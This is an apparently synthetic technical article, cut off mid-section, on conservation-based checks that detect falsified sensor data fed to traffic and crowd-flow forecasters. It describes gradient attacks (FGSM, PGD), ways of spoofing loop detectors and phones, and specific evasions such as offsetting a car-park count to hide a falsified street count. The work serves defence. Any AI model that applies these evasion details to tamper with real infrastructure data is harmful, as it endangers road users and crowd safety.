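# Flow-conservation and consistency checks for detecting adversarial inputs to traffic and mobility forecasters

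## What traffic forecasters take in and how false readings mislead them

A traffic or mobility forecaster is a model that predicts how many people or vehicles will move through each part of a city, or how fast they will travel, over the next minutes or hours. It bases the prediction on a window of recent readings, which come from road sensors, pedestrian counters or the positions that taxis and phones report. Someone who can falsify some of those readings can make the prediction wrong in a direction they choose. Readings altered for that purpose are called an adversarial input.

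Flow conservation is the rule that whatever enters a place must leave it, stay in it, or go into something like a car park or a station entrance, because people and vehicles do not appear or vanish between neighbouring places. A check based on this rule can catch adversarial inputs by comparing incoming readings with one another and flagging those that do not balance, before the forecaster acts on them. How much the check can do depends on what the readings measure, who can change them, and how far a changed reading moves the forecast.

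### The readings

Crowd-flow forecasters work on a grid. Zhang, Zheng and Qi (2016), in *Deep Spatio-Temporal Residual Networks for Citywide Crowd Flows Prediction*, divided Beijing into 32 by 32 cells and used GPS traces from more than 34,000 taxis. For each cell and half-hour, they counted inflow (how often a trace has one point outside the cell and the next inside it) and outflow (the reverse). A taxi that repeatedly crosses a boundary therefore counts more than once. Their data set, TaxiBJ, holds 2 × 32 × 32 = 2,048 numbers for each half-hour. Ali, Butt and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models*, attacked and defended forecasters on these data. They describe the cells as about a kilometre across and treat each count as a number of devices, roughly equal to the number of people.

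Road forecasters mostly use fixed sensors on Californian freeways. According to *How Different from the Past?* (2025), the state's Performance Measurement System (PeMS) gathers readings from about 40,000 detectors every 30 seconds, and the research data sets merge them into five-minute values. Some of these sets record flow (the number of vehicles that passed), and others record speed. Balance checks need flow data because they test whether vehicle counts on either side of a junction add up, as they should, and speeds don't add up this way. The two usual speed sets, METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, took their present form in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (2017), which introduced the forecaster DCRNN. DCRNN links sensors that are close together by road and passes information along the links, so a false reading at one sensor can also disturb the forecasts for its neighbours.

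Pedestrian counters are sparser still. The City of Melbourne publishes hourly counts of people passing each of its counters. *Pedestrian Volume Prediction Using a Diffusion Convolutional Gated Recurrent Unit Model* (2024), for example, trains a forecaster on data from 30 of them. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) kept 58 of 79 counters, choosing those that had stayed in one place, reported reliably and matched a street on the map. Each gives a single total for both walking directions, and the median is 148 people an hour. Together, the 58 counters cover 1.18% of the city's walkable street segments.

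The table compares these data. Its dates and places for the road sensors come from *Addressing Spatial Indistinguishability in Spatiotemporal Prediction via Optimal Transport-Guided Masking* (2026).

| Data set | Places measured | Reading | Interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiBJ | 1,024 grid cells, Beijing | taxis entering and leaving | 30 minutes | parts of 2013–2016 |
| PeMS-D4 (also PeMS04) | 307 road sensors, San Francisco Bay Area | vehicles counted | 5 minutes | January–February 2018 |
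| PEMS-BAY | 325 road sensors, San Francisco Bay Area | speed | 5 minutes | January–June 2017 |
| METR-LA | 207 road sensors, Los Angeles | speed | 5 minutes | March–June 2012 |
| Melbourne | 58 pedestrian counters | people, both directions together | 1 hour | 2019–2024 |

A forecaster's input is a history window, a run of consecutive readings from each place that moves forward one step each time new data arrive. On the road data, the usual window is 12 steps (one hour), and the forecast covers the next 12. One PEMS-BAY input therefore contains 12 × 325 = 3,900 speeds. The Beijing forecaster of Zhang, Zheng and Qi combines readings from the last three to five half-hours with readings from the same time of day on one to four previous days and the same time of the week in one to four previous weeks. Ali and colleagues dropped the daily and weekly parts to compare different models on equal terms.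 In most of their tests, the input is the current half-hour and the five before it, or 12,288 numbers.

### What depends on the forecast

Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, lists navigation, signal control and congestion management as the uses of traffic forecasts. Navigation services route drivers around predicted jams, and *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) warns that false data could reroute enough vehicles to cause gridlock. Some signal controllers use current traffic conditions instead of forecasts, but false data can mislead them too. *MDRC* (2026) deals with corrupted sensor readings at such controllers, and Saleh and Lazos (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, disrupt one with fake vehicle reports.

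The motive for forecasting crowds is safety. Zhang, Zheng and Qi open with the stampede at Shanghai's 2015 New Year's Eve celebrations, which killed 36 people, and argue that a forecast of the inflow would let a city close roads, send warnings or evacuate people in time. An attacker who lowered the predicted inflow on such a night would leave the city without that advance notice. Melbourne's pedestrian counts feed economic indicators and planning decisions as well as safety operations.

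### How a small change moves a forecast a long way

A neural-network forecaster is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses the gradient, which lists how much the prediction error would change if each weight increased slightly, to adjust the weights so that the error falls. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate how much the error would change if each reading increased slightly. To increase the error, the attacker raises the readings whose gradient entries are positive and lowers those whose entries are negative.

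The simplest attack does this once. If *x* is the true input, *g* the gradient and ε the largest change the attacker allows in any reading, the adversarial input is

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent is usually stronger. It takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and brings any reading more than ε from its true value back within that limit. The limit is meant to keep the false readings close to ordinary ones. Ali and colleagues tried limits from 0.01 to 0.1 on counts divided by 1,000, so their attacker could change each inflow or outflow by up to 10 devices at the smallest limit and up to 100 at the largest.

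An attacker's small changes have a large effect because they all push the forecast in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster predicts speed as a weighted sum of 60 readings from five sensors over the past hour, with 40 weights of +0.05 and 20 of −0.05. Random errors of 2 mph in either direction would mostly cancel, typically shifting the forecast by about 0.8 mph. An attacker who raises the readings with positive weights by 2 mph and lowers the others by 2 mph shifts it by 60 × 0.05 × 2 = 6 mph. Real forecasters are not weighted sums, but they respond to small changes roughly as if they were, and an attacker can get the signs of the weights from the gradient.

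Attackers can have different goals. Early work aimed to affect the model's forecasts as a whole. Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, altered readings from 10% of the sensors in PEMS-BAY and raised the average error over the whole network from 1.975 to 6.13. In the attack by Ali and colleagues, the attacker instead chooses a false traffic pattern for the whole city and steers the forecast towards it. Zhang argues that a real attacker would more likely have a local goal, such as making a rival route look slow or keeping traffic away from one location, and would not care about the other few hundred sensors.

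Most of the tests give the attacker the forecaster's weights (white-box access), but an attacker can also train a substitute model on public data, compute the changes on it and send them to the real forecaster. Zhang tried every pairing of five forecasters on three data sets. Changes computed on a substitute always raised the forecaster's error on the target corridor, though by less than changes computed on the forecaster itself. The attacker also needs no inside knowledge to choose which sensors to corrupt. Picking the best-connected ones from the public road map did the most damage in three of Zhang's four comparisons.

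### Who can change the readings

Attackers have the most freedom when they can access the data pipeline. In what Ali and colleagues call the digital setting, the attacker has broken into the software that assembles the input and can raise or lower any number in it, including readings from earlier half-hours, with different changes for each forecast.

Controlling only a few sensors gives an attacker less power, but it is probably more realistic. In the Melbourne study, the attacker can write false counts for a limited set of counters through the cabling that connects them, the gateway that relays their data or the interface where the city's system receives it. The attacker cannot alter data from the other counters, and the false values must be whole numbers within the device's range. Road sensors can also be attacked directly. Most are inductive loops, coils that register the vehicles above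 them, and Zhang cites work showing that electromagnetic interference can fabricate or mask a detection without contact. An attacker who controls a road sensor but not the stored record must report false values for an hour before all 12 of that sensor's readings in the history window are false.

An attacker can also leave the equipment alone and move real devices. In 2020 an artist made a traffic jam appear on Google Maps with 99 smartphones. This attacker can add devices to a cell but cannot remove other people's, which rules out many of the changes computed from the gradient. Ali and colleagues gave their physical attacker between 500 and 15,000 devices and concluded that reaching a chosen forecast this way would take an impractically large number. The method's advantage for the attacker is that devices that really travel from place to place produce readings that balance.

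### Five sensors on one corridor

Zhang (July 2026) gives the clearest figures on local harm. The attacker knows the forecaster's weights and alters the readings of five connected sensors, using 30 steps of projected gradient descent with a limit on the size of the changes. The table shows the mean absolute error (the average distance between forecast and truth) over those five sensors before and after the attack.

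| Forecaster | METR-LA (mph) | PEMS-BAY (mph) | PeMS-D4 (vehicles per 5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 4.0 → 8.8 | 1.9 → 6.1 | 6.2 → 28.4 |
| STGCN | 5.9 → 27.0 | 2.1 → 8.2 | 7.1 → 90.5 |
| DCRNN | 3.8 → 26.4 | 2.0 → 29.0 | 6.2 → 152.7 |
| STTN | 4.7 → 10.3 | 2.1 → 5.5 | 6.5 → 35.6 |
| STAGGCN | 6.5 → 14.4 | 2.1 → 6.7 | 6.3 → 85.1 |

The error at least doubles in every cell. DCRNN's error on PEMS-BAY rises from 2.0 to 29.0 mph, which makes the forecast unusable because it can show a jam on an open freeway. The proportional increase is largest for the PeMS-D4 vehicle counts, where errors reach between 4.6 and 25 times their clean level. Zhang attributes this to the sparseness of that network, where each sensor has fewer neighbours to check its readings against.

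Zhang limits the changes to 0.5 but gives no unit, so their size is less clear. Liu and colleagues used the same figure on speeds scaled from 0 to 1, where it is half the full range, a large change. If the readings were instead divided by their standard deviation, as in the DCRNN paper, 0.5 would be half a standard deviation and much easier to overlook. The table is good evidence that five sensors are enough to wreck a local forecast, but weaker evidence that they can do so with plausible readings.

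An operator who watches only the average error over the network could miss all of this, and a defence scored on that average would look excellent even if it didn't work. PEMS-BAY has 325 sensors. If DCRNN's error rises by 27 mph at five of them and stays the same at the rest, the average rises by 5 × 27 / 325, or about 0.4 mph. For Graph WaveNet, the same calculation gives less than 0.07 mph. These figures are inferred from the table and leave out any effect on neighbouring sensors, but they agree with Zhang's report that the network-wide error barely changes.

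### Hardening the forecaster or checking its input

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial inputs against the current forecaster at each training step and adjusts its weights to predict well despite them. In the 2022 experiments of Liu and colleagues, this reduced the error under attack from about 6.15 to 2.5, while the error on clean data rose only from 2.03 to 2.09. Later results are less encouraging. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tested a general time-series forecaster on San Francisco traffic data, against an attacker who also had to stay under a detector's threshold. The attack raised the error from 0.012 to 0.069, and after adversarial training it still reached 0.065. Zhang found that protection learned against size-limited changes mostly failed against false readings shaped like real congestion.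 Such failures are to be expected, because training a forecaster to ignore false slowdowns that look genuine also trains it to ignore the real ones it has to respond to.

An input check examines the readings before the forecast and accepts or flags them, without changing the forecaster. The test need not use the forecaster's weights, and Ali and colleagues point out that theirs can go in front of an already trained model of any design. A check also alerts the operator that somebody may be tampering with the data, which a hardened forecaster does not do. The two approaches can work together. Zhang's detector, VetTraffic, passes its detection results to an adversarially trained forecaster as an additional input. However, a check can wrongly flag untampered data, and it gives no protection against an input it accepts.

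### Misses and false alarms

Two rates describe how often a check errs. The miss rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Suppose a check examines 10,000 clean inputs and 200 adversarial ones, with these invented results:

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Clean inputs | 9,950 | 50 | 10,000 |

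The miss rate is 10 / 200 = 5% and the false-alarm rate is 50 / 10,000 = 0.5%. For a forecaster that receives a new input every half-hour, a 0.5% false-alarm rate means about one false alarm every four days. Both rates are needed to judge a check, since it could avoid all false alarms by never flagging anything, or all misses by flagging everything.

Papers name these error rates differently, and the abbreviation FAR has two meanings. Ali and colleagues use it for the false acceptance rate, their name for the miss rate (attacks let through), while Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues use it for the false-alarm rate (honest data flagged).

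A miss rate also counts every adversarial input that the check accepts equally, whether it shifts the forecast by 1 mph or by 29. An attacker who has to make smaller changes to get past the check may raise the miss rate while doing less harm, so evaluations also need to report the forecast error that the accepted inputs cause.

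## Writing down the balance the readings must obey

All balance checks rest on one piece of bookkeeping. For any place with a clear boundary, the number of people or vehicles there at the end of an interval equals the number there at the start, plus those who arrived, minus those who left:

N(t+1) = N(t) + I(t) − O(t) + S(t) − K(t).

N is the number of people or vehicles present, I is the inflow across the boundary, and O is the outflow. S is the number that join the measured network at sources, and K is the number that leave it at sinks. Car parks and station entrances are examples, and most such points are both sources and sinks.

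Suppose a street holds 40 vehicles at 9:00. Over the next five minutes 125 drive in, 118 drive out, 6 come out of a car park and 3 go into it, so the street should hold 50 at 9:05. If the entry sensor reports 95 vehicles instead of 125, the sum gives 20. If an observer counts 50 on the street, the conservation residual is 30, the amount by which the measured or estimated flows fail to balance.

The equation always holds for the vehicles themselves, but whether it holds for the readings depends on what the sensors leave out. Most sensors measure only I and O, few measure N directly, and many car parks report nothing. The useful form of the equation therefore depends on which unmeasured terms can safely be dropped for each kind of data.

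### Junctions

A street junction can hold very few vehicles. If nobody can park inside it, N changes by only a handful over an hour while hundreds or thousands of vehicles pass through, so the equation reduces to the total entering being equal to the total leaving. If 600, 400, 500 and 300 vehicles enter a crossroads in an hour, about 1,800 must leave it. If the exit counters total 1,650, the residual is 150.

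The check only works if every arm has a counter. If the northern exit has none, almost any number of missing cars could have left that way, and a falsified count elsewhere only changes how many cars must have used that exit for the totals to balance. The interval also has to be long enough that queues have little effect on the balance. If 20 cars reach a red light just before a five-minute interval ends and drive off in the next one, the residual is 20 in one direction and then 20 in the other, even though every sensor is correct. A counter whose clock runs late has a similar effect.

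*Detection of Invalid Loop Detector Data in Urban Areas* describes a check of this sort at signalled intersections. The check found inaccurate data that had passed the basic quality checks. In some cases, however, readings from the upstream detectors also conflicted with one another. This made it unclear whether the check's result was reliable, and the researchers went out to observe the traffic.

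### A closed city grid

An equality follows from the way Zhang and colleagues count inflow and outflow, using pairs of consecutive points on a GPS trace. Take any pair whose points lie in two different cells, first *a* and then *b*. It adds one to the outflow of *a*, one to the inflow of *b* and nothing anywhere else. Pairs that stay within a cell add nothing at all. Summed over the whole grid, then,

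total inflow = total outflow.

For example, a taxi whose successive points lie in cells A, A, B, D, D and B makes three moves. Cells A, B and D each gain one unit of outflow. Cell B gains two units of inflow and cell D gains one, so total inflow and total outflow are both three.

The equality no longer includes storage, sources or sinks, because it counts crossings, not the taxis present. A driver who switches on the GPS in the middle of the city adds a taxi to one cell's N without adding to any cell's inflow. The equality still depends on two conditions. The first is that the grid is closed. A taxi that drives in from beyond the edge adds an inflow with no matching outflow, so unless whoever prepares the data cuts the traces at the edge, the totals will differ by the net number of arrivals.

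The second condition is that a move's outflow and inflow fall in the same interval. Zhang and colleagues meet it by applying their definition to the traces within one interval. Their other data set, BikeNYC, comes from New York's bike-sharing system and records only where and when each ride started and ended. If the outflow is counted in the interval when a ride starts and the inflow in the interval when it ends, every ride that starts in one interval and ends in another unbalances both.

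The city-wide total is a weak constraint because it gives only one equation for the 2,048 numbers in each half-hour of TaxiBJ. It can show that something is wrong but not where. A finer test compares each cell with the cells around it. CaV-detect, the check by Ali and colleagues, does this by bounding a cell's inflow by its neighbours' outflow. This requires short gaps between position fixes. A taxi at 60 km/h crosses a kilometre-wide cell in a minute, so with fixes two minutes apart it can leave one cell and reappear two cells away. The city-wide totals still match, but the new cell's inflow includes a taxi that is missing from its neighbours' outflow.

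### A stretch of road

On a freeway, the boundary consists of two detector stations, one upstream and one downstream, plus any ramps between them. The version in *Freeway Loop Detector Data Reconciliation Based on Vehicle Conservation* by de Souza (2019) is

N(t+1) = N(t) + c₁(t) − c₂(t) + f(t) − g(t),

where c₁ and c₂ are the upstream and downstream counts, *f* is the count on the on-ramp and *g* the count on the off-ramp. The ramps are sources and sinks with their own sensors, so they cause no trouble as long as the sensors work.

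N is harder to deal with, since a kilometre of road can store a lot of vehicles and a queue can form or clear within minutes. The upstream and downstream counts for a given interval therefore need not match. What remains is an inequality. The number of vehicles on the segment cannot fall below zero, and it cannot exceed the jam capacity, which is the number that fit when traffic is at a standstill:

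0 ≤ N ≤ N_jam.

To apply this, the operator has to calculate N by adding up the counts from some starting time, and every counting error stays in the sum. A one-kilometre lane carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour at 100 km/h holds 15 vehicles at any moment, and would hold about 150 if jammed solid. If the downstream counter misses 2% of the vehicles, 30 an hour seem to enter and never leave. Even without an attacker, the calculated N passes 150 after about five hours if the sum started at zero, or four and a half if it started at the true 15. If the upstream counter misses 2% instead, the calculated N drops from 15 to below zero in half an hour.

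Bias causes this drift. If a counter had a 3% chance of getting each vehicle wrong, and was as likely to count it twice as to miss it, most of the errors would cancel. After five hours and 7,500 vehicles, the typical error would be about √(7,500 × 0.03) = 15 vehicles, compared with 150 for a steady 2% undercount. De Souza cites earlier measurements in which loops in good working order miscount by around 3%. The sum drifts when those errors are mostly in one direction.

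Occasionally resetting N from another estimate corrects drift, but it also helps an attacker because the inequality is loose. On the example lane, an attacker could add 135 fake vehicles before the calculated number of vehicles reached the jam capacity, and could start again after each reset.

The table sets out the forms of the balance and what each one needs.

| Place | Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
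| Whole grid | total inflow = total outflow | no traces cross the outer edge; both halves of a move fall in the same interval |
| Grid cell | inflow is at most the neighbours' combined outflow | as above, with fixes close enough together that no trace skips a cell |
| Junction | vehicles entering = vehicles leaving | a counter on every arm; aligned clocks; short queues; no parking inside |
| Road segment | number present lies between zero and jam capacity | counters on all ramps; aligned clocks; regular resets to remove drift |

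### Finding broken detectors

Traffic engineers used vehicle balance to find faulty detectors long before anyone proposed using it to detect attacks, and their measurements show how badly data can violate the balance without any attack. In *Estimation and Prediction of Travel Time from Loop Detector Data*, partly published with Laurence Rilett, Vanajakshi (2004) examined three stations half a mile apart on the I-35 freeway in San Antonio, Texas. The test adds up the lanes at each station, includes the ramp counts and compares the running totals since midnight. Vehicles have been "created" if the downstream total exceeds the upstream total, and "lost" if the upstream total leads by more vehicles than the road can hold.

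At 25 feet per vehicle, half a mile holds 105 vehicles per lane, or 315 across three lanes. Vanajakshi set a more generous limit of 500. The data still failed the balance after passing the usual tests on individual detectors, which look for missing intervals, values outside set limits and impossible combinations of speed, volume and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is over the loop). On 11 February 2003, the third station's running total was consistently above the second's, and between 6 and 7 in the evening it was above the first's as well. By then each station had counted roughly 50,000 vehicles, so the limit was only about 1% of that count.

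Those three totals came from eleven detectors, and the imbalance did not identify which of them was at fault. Nobody had counted by hand at each detector to find out. Vanajakshi therefore treated all of them as equally suspect and used an optimisation program to adjust every station's totals until they satisfied the bounds. For the evening hour in which the third station's total exceeded the other two, the program made all three equal. This is a reasonable way to repair accidental errors, but with falsified counts it would pull the genuine readings towards the false ones, so it is better for a security check to raise an alarm than to adjust the counts silently.

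De Souza's later method uses occupancy to keep the calculated N from drifting. If a loop detects the average vehicle over 6.5 metres of travel, an occupancy of 10% corresponds to 0.10 / 6.5 vehicles per metre, or about 15 per kilometre, and 30% corresponds to about 46. De Souza's usual settings would then allow a kilometre of lane with those readings at its two ends to hold between 0.7 × 15 and 1.3 × 46 vehicles, or roughly 11 to 60. This range is much tighter than 0 to 150 and doesn't depend on past counts. But the occupancy and the count come from the same loop, so an attacker who controls its output can falsify both.

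The method also gives each station a bias factor, a constant for how much it over- or undercounts relative to one trusted station. In a two-hour simulation, de Souza made the station just upstream of a bottleneck miss 6% of vehicles and double-count 2%. The raw counts implied a negative number of vehicles on the road. Over 20 runs, the corrected counts recovered that station's total flow to within 0.21%, but the estimated number of vehicles on the segment was still off by about 10% on average.

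Real data from the US-101 freeway in California also failed to balance. On most days of 2018, the count at one station, including its on-ramp, exceeded the count downstream by about 5%, or 75 vehicles an hour at a flow of 1,500. Data for one lane at another station were missing, and the raw counts gave impossible densities along the whole stretch. These readings came from PeMS, the source of several standard data sets for traffic forecasters. On 2 January 2019, PeMS classed only 70% of its detectors as healthy.

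An operator could learn a steady 5% surplus and subtract it, much as the bias factor does, but an attacker who inflates a counter by a constant 5% produces the same pattern. Balance data alone cannot distinguish the two, so any learned correction needs to come from a period when the operator has good reason to trust the sensors.

### Why speed has no balance of its own

When two roads carrying 800 and 700 vehicles an hour merge, the road they form carries 1,500. Speeds do not add this way, so traffic arriving at 60 and 40 mph does not leave the merge at 100. Speed is a property of the vehicles that pass, and it does not accumulate on a segment either.

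Speed enters the balance only through density, the number of vehicles per kilometre, because flow equals density times speed. The example lane's 1,500 vehicles an hour could be 15 vehicles per kilometre at 100 km/h or 30 per kilometre at 50 km/h, and in either case vehicles enter and leave at the same rate. If a data set contains only speeds, some set of densities can always reconcile the readings. For example, if the real flow were 100 vehicles an hour along the whole road, a sensor reporting 100 km/h would imply one vehicle per kilometre, and a neighbour falsely reporting 5 km/h would imply 20. Both densities are possible, and no vehicle has to appear or vanish between the sensors. A false speed above zero in METR-LA or PEMS-BAY therefore cannot violate conservation by itself.

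Adding vehicle counts to the speeds removes that freedom, but loops usually measure a different average speed from the one in the formula. The formula uses the average over the vehicles on a stretch of road, while a loop averages over the vehicles that pass it, and fast vehicles pass more often. If half of the 1,500 vehicles drive at 100 km/h and half at 50 km/h, the true density is 7.5 + 15 = 22.5 vehicles per kilometre. Dividing 1,500 by the loop's average of 75 km/h gives 20, which is 11% too low even though the sensors are working correctly.

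### Testing whether any real traffic could fit the data

Phones and navigation devices in cars, known as probes, mostly report positions and speeds. Canepa, Bayen and Claudel (2013), in *Spoofing cyber attack detection in probe-based traffic monitoring systems*, found a way to bring such reports into the balance. They used the Lighthill–Whitham–Richards model, which treats traffic as a fluid. Its first component is conservation, written for a very short piece of road:

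∂k/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0.

Here *k* is density, *q* is flow, *t* is time and *x* is distance along the road. The equation means that density at a point rises at a rate equal to the flow arriving there minus the flow leaving. The second component is a fixed relation between flow and density. Flow is zero on an empty road, rises with density up to the road's capacity, and falls back to zero in a standing jam.

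The relation limits the speeds that are possible at a given flow. Suppose the example lane has a free speed of 100 km/h, a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour and a jam density of 150 vehicles per kilometre, and that flow rises linearly with density up to capacity, then falls linearly to zero at jam density. A steady flow of 1,500 vehicles an hour is then possible only if traffic is free, with 15 vehicles per kilometre at 100 km/h, or congested, with about 52 per kilometre at 29 km/h. Phone reports of 10 km/h all along the lane fit neither state. Reports of 29 km/h could be true, but for the lane to have gone from free to congested, about 37 more vehicles must have entered than left. If the counters at the two ends show no such surplus, some of the data must be false.

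That reasoning is easy for one lane in a steady state but very hard to do by hand when traffic varies and every sensor has an error margin. Canepa and colleagues showed that, under this model, data from different types of sensors can be written as linear inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. These unknowns represent either-or conditions, such as whether a stretch of road is free-flowing or congested. A standard solver then searches for a traffic state that satisfies all the inequalities. If it finds one, the data pass. If none exists, at least one reading is wrong by more than its error margin, or the model does not describe the road.

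They ran the test on an attack scenario with data from Mobile Century, a field experiment with GPS phones in cars, and from Mobile Millennium, a monitoring system then operating in Northern California. They propose using the test to detect false data in real time and to work out offline the worst an attack could do. The scenario shows that the test can run on real traffic data, but measuring its miss rate and false-alarm rate would take many attacks and many ordinary days. Canepa and Claudel (2016), in *Networked Traffic State Estimation Involving Mixed Fixed-mobile Sensor Data Using Hamilton-Jacobi equations*, later extended the mathematics to a network of highways to estimate traffic from a mix of fixed and mobile sensors.

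The fixed relation between density and flow is the part most likely to fail on genuine data. Ghosh and Roy (2025), in *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns*, list driver behaviour, road condition, weather and incidents as causes of change in traffic parameters. If rain lowers the free speed on the example lane to 80 km/h, accurate phone readings will show a speed that the dry-weather relation rules out. Ghosh and Roy therefore run several traffic models in parallel, one for each driving pattern, and raise an alarm only if the smallest of their residuals is too large. This should prevent a rain shower from setting off the alarm, but it also means that false data can avoid detection by fitting just one of the models. They tested the method in simulation, against attacks on the signals that control entry from a ramp.

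### WATCHERS, a conservation check that failed

Computer networks provide an older example of a conservation check used against a deliberate attacker. Routers pass packets of data from one to the next towards their destination, and an attacker who controls a router can make it discard them. WATCHERS, a protocol from the late 1990s, was meant to find such routers by checking that all the data sent into a router and not addressed to it came out again (Puketza, 1998, *WATCHERS*). The routers counted the traffic passing through their neighbours and regularly shared the counts. If a neighbour took in more than it passed on, they stopped sending it packets.

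Hughes, Aura and Bishop (2000) showed in *Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols* that an attacker could defeat WATCHERS because it relied on conservation of flow without sufficiently verifying the assumptions under which the law holds. They suggested improvements that would make WATCHERS' use of the law valid.

Raffo (2005) points out in *Detecting bad behaviors* that correct totals do not prove that the right packets arrived, because a router can alter the packets it forwards without changing their number. Vehicle counts have the same limitation. If a hundred vehicles enter and a hundred leave, the totals will balance even if an attacker has swapped the readings of two exits.

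The balance check also depends on who supplies the numbers. Mızrak, Marzullo and Savage, in *Fault-Tolerant Forwarding in the Face of Malicious Routers*, give the example of packets that travel from one router through a second to a third. If the third receives fewer packets than the first reports sending, it cannot determine whether the second dropped some or the first overstated its count. A residual between two road counters is ambiguous in the same way. Raffo's version of the balance takes the figures for a suspect router from its neighbours, not the router itself. This prevents a router from hiding its own misbehaviour with false figures, but it fails if a neighbour also reports false figures.

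Even without an attack, congested networks drop packets, deliver them out of order and occasionally corrupt them, so Mızrak, Cheng and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting and Isolating Malicious Routers*, reject strict equality between what one router sends and another receives. Mızrak, Marzullo and Savage (2007), in *Detecting Malicious Packet Losses*, object to a fixed allowance for losses because it has to cover the largest non-malicious loss, which lets an attacker discard that many packets unnoticed. Dropping a few well-chosen packets is enough to do damage, since losing the one that opens a connection typically causes a delay of three seconds or more. The protocol they propose uses traffic rates and buffer sizes to calculate when a queue should have overflowed, and treats a packet lost while there was still room as suspicious. Work on WATCHERS had stopped by then, partly because it could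 not tell congestion from attack.

In traffic data, the easiest assumption to abuse is probably that the sources and sinks are known. Suppose a street's balance includes the count from a car park, and an attacker can alter both that count and the one at the end of the street. If the attacker reports 60 fewer vehicles at the end of the street and 60 more entering the car park, the residual doesn't change. The operator could ignore the car park's counter and allow for unmeasured arrivals and departures with a limit learned from past data, as Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues do for pedestrians. The attacker then can't use that counter, but can falsify the street count by as much as the limit allows.

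## Checking inflow and outflow on a city grid

CaV-detect, by Ali and colleagues, is named for its consistency and validity checks, and an input must pass both. The validity check limits each cell's inflow by its neighbours' outflow, and its outflow by their inflow. The consistency check compares the past readings in a new input with the readings received earlier for the same times.

### The history check

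With six half-hours in each input, the 10:30 input holds the counts from 8:00 to 10:30, and the previous one holds those from 7:30 to 10:00. Five half-hours appear in both, and their counts should match if the data is unaltered.

CaV-detect stores the last five inputs and compares the new one with each of them. The new input shares five half-hours with the most recent, four with the one before that, and so on down to one with the oldest. That makes 15 comparisons of the whole city, or 30,720 pairs of counts. The score is the sum of the absolute differences,

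γ_c = Σₖ |X(t) − X(t−k)|, for k = 1 to 5,

where X(t) is the new input, X(t−k) is the input received k half-hours earlier, and the subtraction covers only the half-hours that both contain. The check flags the new input if γ_c is above zero.

This check works against attackers who calculate new changes for every forecast. Suppose a cell's true inflow at 10:00 is 240 and the attacker may change it by up to 10. When the 10:00 count is the newest reading, the gradient might lead the attacker to raise it to 250. Half an hour later, the same count is one step older and affects the forecast differently, so the gradient might lead the attacker to lower it to 230. The check then finds a difference of 20 between the two inputs. To avoid this, the attacker would have to repeat the same false value in all six inputs that contain the 10:00 count, but the standard attacks calculate the changes for each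 forecast separately.

The history check does not use conservation. It detects only changes to a count, so it misses a count that was false when it first arrived and then stayed the same. It also cannot check the newest half-hour, which has no earlier copy. An operator could get much the same protection by saving each half-hour's counts on arrival and building every input from the saved copies, so that later changes to old readings never reached the forecaster. The check is still useful if an attacker can alter the input after the software has assembled it but cannot reach the saved copies.

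TaxiBJ is a finished archive with one value for each cell and time, so clean inputs made from it always agree on the values they share. In a live service, some taxis may lose their signal and upload their positions late. A count of 240 may then become 246 by the next half-hour, and a rule that flags any difference will treat the correction as an attack. The operator can ignore late data, which makes the counts less accurate, or tolerate small revisions, which lets an attacker make revisions of the same size.

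### The flow check

A device that enters a cell must have left another cell nearby. Ali and colleagues take "nearby" to mean the other 24 cells in the 5 by 5 block centred on the cell. Each cell then has to satisfy two inequalities:

inflow of the cell ≤ combined outflow of its 24 neighbours,

outflow of the cell ≤ combined inflow of its 24 neighbours.

The block extends two cells in every direction, which allows for taxis whose recorded positions skip a cell. A 3-by-3 block would give tighter limits but cause false alarms for these taxis.

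To run the check, the software slides two 5 by 5 templates across the grid. One has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, so it picks out the cell itself. The other has a zero in the centre and ones elsewhere, so it adds up the neighbours. Subtracting one result from the other gives two numbers for each cell:

inflow excess = inflow of the cell − outflow of the neighbours,

outflow excess = outflow of the cell − inflow of the neighbours.

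A positive excess breaks the rule. Checking one input involves 12,288 of these inequalities but takes fewer than 300,000 additions, which is trivial for a computer.

The paper illustrates a failure with a cell that reports five arriving devices when only three left the cells around it. Here are two larger cases with invented counts:

| | Busy cell | Quiet cell |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 180 | 80 |
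| Neighbours' combined outflow | 800 | 50 |
| Inflow excess | −620 | +30 |
| Outflow | 170 | 60 |
| Neighbours' combined inflow | 790 | 150 |
| Outflow excess | −620 | −90 |

The busy cell passes easily. The quiet cell fails because its reported inflow is 80 devices, but a total of only 50 left the places they could have come from. If its true inflow was 45, the attacker added 35. The same 35 added to the busy cell would have gone unnoticed.

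### The test against a blind attacker

Ali and colleagues first tested CaV-detect against a blind attacker, one who does not know a check is in place. This attacker does know the forecaster's weights and can change any number in the input.

The attacks targeted three forecasters trained on TaxiBJ. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network with five hidden layers and no built-in information about the map. T-GCN passes information between linked cells and then through time. ST-ResNet, designed by Zhang, Zheng and Qi, processes the inflow and outflow grids much as an image network processes a picture.

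The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), and i-FGSM, which divides FGSM's single change equally among many steps. PGD and i-FGSM each took 500 steps. The limits on the change to each count were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 100 devices.

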